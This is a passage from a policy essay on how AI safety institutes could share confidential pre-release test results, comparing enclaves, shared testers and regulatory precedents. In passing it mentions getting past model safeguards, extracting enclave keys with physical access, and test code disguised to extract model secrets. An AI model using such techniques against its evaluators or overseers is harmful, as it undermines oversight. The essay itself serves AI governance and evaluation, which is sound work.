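This would answer several objections. The developer would deal with one team, the unprotected model would run at one site, and no transcripts or design documents would leave that site. The developer could also approve the form of the page once, in advance, instead of approving every finding for every recipient. Adan and colleagues make the related point that sharing results keeps all the institutes informed even if only some can test.

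The other nine would have to trust the tester, though. If it missed a flaw, everyone would miss it. If each team had a 20% chance of missing a given flaw (again an invented figure), two teams working independently would both miss it only 4% of the time. The tester would also choose what to look for, and might not test the model in Kiswahili or Korean.

The bigger weakness is political. UK AISI would be a natural choice as tester, but in September 2026 it went without early access for at least 17 days. If the other members had relied on it, they would all have lost their early warnings too. CAISI would be less likely to lose access, but choosing it would let the US government decide what the other nine members learned. Appointing both institutes would help catch flaws that one might miss, and would reduce but not remove the dependence on the US government.

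### Visiting testers

Members that don't want to rely on someone else's conclusions could send people to a host that has access, such as UK AISI. The visitors would work at its secure site, where they could read the full logs, question the host's staff and run a few tests of their own on its computers. They would go home with a summary that the host and the developer had checked.

A visitor who has read the logs can tell colleagues in Singapore whether a finding is sound, which they couldn't judge from a one-page summary. The logs stay with the host, and the developer doesn't have to trust a second institute to keep the model secure. Visitors could also bring knowledge that the host lacks, as the translators and reviewers did in the Network's joint exercises.

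Places would be scarce. If the host had room for two visitors per model and tested four major models a year, it could offer eight places a year to nine other members. An institute with a dozen staff would also find it hard to spare a good tester for several weeks, and visits to an American site might need an export licence. Even if the host inspected visitors' notes, they would remember what they had seen. Officials who come home knowing about a serious danger will probably feel they have to tell their minister, even if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

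### Sending a test and getting back a score

A member could also send its test to an institute with access, which would run it on the unreleased model and return only the score. Members could then find out what they most wanted to know about a model without having access to it. The Network did something similar when Singapore ran fraud tasks that Kenya had written, though the models were probably all public.

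A test score reveals far less than a full transcript, which can run to millions of words. In rough terms, a score on a 40-task test carries at most log₂ 41, or about 5.4 bits of information, because there are 41 possible scores. A list of which tasks the model solved carries up to 40 bits, and a yes-or-no answer on whether it passed a threshold carries at most one. The host could therefore limit what each member learns by capping the number of tests and rounding the scores.

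But the number of bits is a poor measure of their value. A rival might pay a great deal to learn whether an unreleased model can take over a company's network, and that answer takes only one bit. So the developer still has a commercial secret to protect, though a much smaller one.

The sender can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or a fault in the set-up, as happened with Llama in the first joint exercise. It also has to give its private test to the host, and if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can read the questions too and might train on them. The host would have to inspect the code it received, since someone could disguise an attempt to extract the model's secrets as a test.

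### Hiding the model and the test from each other

Some computer hardware can deal with part of this. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read. A test inside one would go roughly like this:

1. The developer and the institute agree on a program that will run the test, and both check its code.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed record, called an attestation, that proves no other program is running there.
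3. The developer sends the model's weights in encrypted form, and the institute sends its questions the same way. Each releases its key only after checking the attestation.
4. The program runs the test, outputs the agreed score and erases the rest.

A model can be tested in a system where the developer never sees the questions and the institute never sees the weights or the answers. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this with UK AISI and Anthropic, using GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions in place of the secret material. The trial showed that the steps can work together, but not that a developer would put its best model into such a system.

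Developers have some reason to hesitate, because enclaves are not perfectly secure. In 2025, researchers attached cheap equipment to a computer's memory and extracted keys from chips that run enclaves. The attack requires physical access, so the risk depends heavily on who houses the machine. Computing directly on encrypted data avoids the need to trust a chip, but it slows large models down enormously.

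The method also works only for fixed questions that a program can score. A person trying to get past a model's safeguards needs to read each refusal before choosing the next attempt, and a hacking test needs a realistic network for the model to attack. Pre-deployment access matters most for these two kinds of test. A wrong score would also be especially hard to explain, because nobody could read the model's answers. And hardware doesn't affect whether a home government will allow the test, or whether a regulator that receives a worrying score will act on it.

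### Sharing after release

Institutes could instead keep everything secret until the model launches and then circulate the full report. This would remove much of the commercial objection, and the Network could make it the default. For example, members might agree to send one another their reports within two weeks of a launch, except for passages that the developer had identified as dangerous or as trade secrets. Reports would then go out even if the developer never responded, whereas now a lack of response usually prevents sharing.

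A warning timed to the public launch would arrive too late to help anyone prepare, but it could be timed to the announcement instead. UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos in April 2026, while the public still could not use the model, and every government in the Network could read them without an agreement. This approach would give other countries useful notice with very little downside when developers begin with a restricted release, but no notice when they announce and launch a model at the same time.

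### What other fields have done

Governments have shared company secrets in other fields for decades. The three precedents below differ in who holds the secret and why that party tolerates the sharing.

| | Securities regulators (IOSCO) | Drug regulators (Project Orbis) | Nuclear inspectors (IAEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secret | A national regulator, which uses its legal powers to get records from banks and brokers | The drug company, which submits its data to each regulator | The state and the operator of the plant |
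| What protects it | National law and the confidentiality terms of a shared memorandum | American disclosure rules and each partner's written promise of secrecy | The agency's statute and its inspection agreement with the state |
| How members qualify | Existing members check that their laws let them collect and share records | They make confidentiality arrangements with the US regulator, which coordinates the reviews | States accept inspections by treaty and may reject individual inspectors |

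### Securities regulators: one text for about 130 authorities

A trader in Singapore buys shares in an American company the day before someone makes a takeover bid for it. The US regulator suspects the trader had inside information, but a bank in Singapore has the account records. The US regulator therefore asks Singapore's regulator, which gets the records from the bank and sends them on.

Securities regulators used to rely on bilateral agreements to share sensitive information. In 2002 their international organisation, IOSCO, adopted a multilateral memorandum, which about 130 authorities have since signed. Linking 130 authorities in pairs would take 8,385 bilateral agreements (130 × 129 ÷ 2). Regulators from all nine countries in the Network, including Kenya, have signed the memorandum. Requests under it rose from 56 in 2003 to more than 3,000 a year by the mid-2010s.

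The memorandum has succeeded without being legally binding, which makes it more relevant to the Network. Its strength comes from the admission process. Applicants answer detailed questions about their laws and provide the legal texts, and a team drawn from existing members examines the answers. A country whose bank-secrecy law blocks sharing has to change the law before its regulator can sign. IOSCO later put pressure on members that had not signed by restricting their rights.

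A regulator that receives records may use them to enforce securities law, but it needs the sender's permission for most other purposes. If someone else demands the records, for instance through a court, the regulator must tell the sender before handing them over and use any legal exemption it has. The sender may refuse a request if granting it would break the sender's own law or harm the national interest, but it must give reasons.

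The Network could adopt much of this. Its members could review one another's freedom-of-information laws and security, and admit only those that pass to a sharing agreement. A developer's lawyers could then read one assessment instead of studying nine foreign legal systems. Requiring reasons for a refusal would also improve on "as appropriate", the qualifier in the Network's mission statement.

The comparison fails mainly because the bank has to give Singapore's regulator its records. The regulator can share them without risking its access, whereas UK AISI could lose its access if it annoyed a developer. Sharing on request also works better for trades than for models. The Americans know which trade they are asking about, but Kenya can't ask for a test result if it doesn't know that the model exists, so members would have to volunteer warnings. Finally, regulators can accept an exception for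 the national interest because share dealings rarely involve it, but a government could invoke that exception for almost any result on hacking or biological weapons.

### Drug regulators: reviewing the same secret together

Project Orbis deals with products that are not yet on sale, so it is closer to pre-deployment testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started it in 2019 so that several countries could review new cancer drugs at the same time. Its partners are the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Five Network members, including the United States, therefore already review one another's unreleased products in this field.

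The company applies to each participating regulator. It sets out its data and its case in a shared document, and the FDA adds its own assessment. The reviewers discuss problems on joint calls, then each regulator makes its own decision. In the first case, the American, Australian and Canadian regulators approved a two-drug combination for cancer of the womb lining on the same day in September 2019.

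Not every partner gets the same treatment in every case. There are three types of review:

- **Type A:** the company applies to the partner within about a month of applying to the FDA, and the regulators work together throughout.
- **Type B:** the partner's application comes later, so the reviews overlap but the decisions come at different times.
- **Type C:** the FDA has already finished, or nearly finished, and shares its written review.

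The programme's organisers counted 60 applications, for 16 projects, and 38 approvals in its first year. Companies typically applied to the FDA and to a partner less than three weeks apart. The partners approved drugs almost as quickly as the FDA, taking a median of 4.4 months compared with 4.2.

US rules allow the FDA to give confidential commercial information to foreign officials if their agency has the legal authority to protect it and promises in writing to do so. Sharing trade secrets, such as a drug's manufacturing process, generally requires the owner's written permission. A similar division would make sense for AI, with test results treated like confidential commercial information and training methods like trade secrets.

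Drug companies cooperate because they can't sell in Australia or Canada without approval there, and a joint review gets them approved sooner. Probably the most important difference is that an AI developer can already launch in both countries whenever it chooses, so a joint review wouldn't save it any time. Drug companies have also usually patented, and so published, a new molecule long before regulators see the data, whereas AI developers depend heavily on secrecy. And drug reviewers had months for a review, while institutes often have only a few weeks.

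The three types could still be useful without an approval system. Institutes with early access could work together as in Type A, and the rest could receive the finished report as in Type C. This would make the idea of sharing after release more concrete, without assuming that all ten members have equal access.

### Nuclear inspectors: a conclusion without the design

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the closest existing example of a single tester working for all countries. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. They see sensitive plants, but the agency reports its conclusions to other governments while keeping industrial secrets confidential. Its staff report to the agency rather than to their home governments.

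Inspectors can sometimes check what they need to without seeing the sensitive information itself. In 2004 Brazil covered the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant with panels to keep their design secret. After months of argument, Brazil and the inspectors agreed on a way to check the material going in and out without a full view of the machines.

AI models are harder to check than uranium, which inspectors can weigh. Experts disagree about which test scores show danger, and the next model may need a different test. IAEA inspections also rest on treaties that took many years to negotiate. The five countries that the main treaty recognises as nuclear powers still do not have to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, though the United States voluntarily opens some of its civilian sites. If the countries with the leading AI developers insisted on the same exception, a similar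 arrangement for AI would be least effective in the countries where it mattered most.

### Hungary's plan for EU teams inside AI companies

Hungary wants to put public inspectors inside AI companies. In October 2026 it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team, or FAST, made up of experts from across the EU. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that these experts would take part while a model was still being developed and tested, assess its risks, and slow or stop its development if necessary. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December. He argued that voluntary promises by developers were not enough, and that European countries would achieve far more together than separately.

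The proposal would greatly reduce the number of agreements needed for 27 countries, which would have to make 135 if each reached its own agreement with five developers. It also fits what some developers already do, since Anthropic and OpenAI have let private evaluators work inside their companies. Tanács pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive had made similar suggestions about outside experts.

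No outside evaluator is known to have the power to stop a model's development, and a developer in California would have strong reasons to keep out a team that could. It is also doubtful that existing EU law covers a new model still in development. In September, the US government didn't want British researchers to test American models first, and it would be unlikely to welcome foreign officials with a right to stop that work. A FAST without that power might gain access more easily.

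Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, accepts that access is necessary but doubts that it is enough, because developers still define many of the terms that outsiders use to judge them. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI counted the model's refusal of a dangerous task as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done it. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but it is a judgement about which mistake is worse. An inspector who watched the whole test could still mistake the score for a plain measurement.

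Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such choices. Developers would be free to choose, but would record what they chose and why. The proposal concerns EU enforcement, but a list like this would also help an institute that received another institute's conclusions and couldn't ask questions.

### A convention in 2027?

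Other governments want rules that cover more of the world. On 22 September 2026, the Dutch government published a statement in which the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries called for mandatory testing of AI models before release. Outside experts would get enough access to judge the risks. Governments would share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region could get "trusted evaluation". The signatories also suggested that UN members consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when a model crosses an agreed threshold.

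*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of Australia, Canada and Singapore and the president of the European Commission signed the call. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan did not. The Network's members are therefore split, and neither of the two countries with the best access to unreleased models, the United States and the United Kingdom, signed. The governments that signed are mostly asking for something that others would have to provide.

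In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies. The call came when the committee published its first report, after starting a long inquiry into AI in October. It heard first from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from four large companies, and finally from UK AISI and government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee sees a convention as one of five approaches that may all be necessary, alongside new domestic laws and a duty on developers to prevent harm, and warns that each has limits on its own.

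The UK government's plan, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Burnham urged countries to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

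The independent checks matter most for the Network. The compact could settle who carries them out and which governments see the results, or it could leave both questions to bilateral deals, as now. In the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister promised full details of Britain's G20 priorities, but only after the group's summit in Miami.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, supports using the G20 presidency to seek global guardrails but argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. That argument is hard to dispute for a convention on keeping AI under control, since most of the strongest models come from those two countries. But including China would make it harder to share test results. American developers are unlikely to let their unreleased models' weaknesses circulate in the G20, which includes both China and Russia.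 The G20 also leaves out Singapore and Kenya, which belong to the Network, although Kenya is represented through the African Union.

A global convention would therefore probably be limited to less sensitive material, such as reports of past incidents and short warnings that leave out the method. More detailed findings would need a smaller group. The technology news site DIGIT reported that a British minister, Cooper, was expected to call on allies to share information about new AI threats much as they do on military matters. That could give close allies fuller warnings, but Britain already has such channels with Canada and the other Five Eyes countries, and most of the Network's members are outside them.

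The Network could start sharing sensitive information without a treaty. Securities regulators built their system on a non-binding text, and ten institutes could begin by agreeing who qualifies to receive a one-page warning. They would then have to persuade five companies to add a clause to their testing agreements that lets the institutes share such warnings. The US government could still object, but a page of conclusions is much harder to describe as a threat to American security than a copy of the model.
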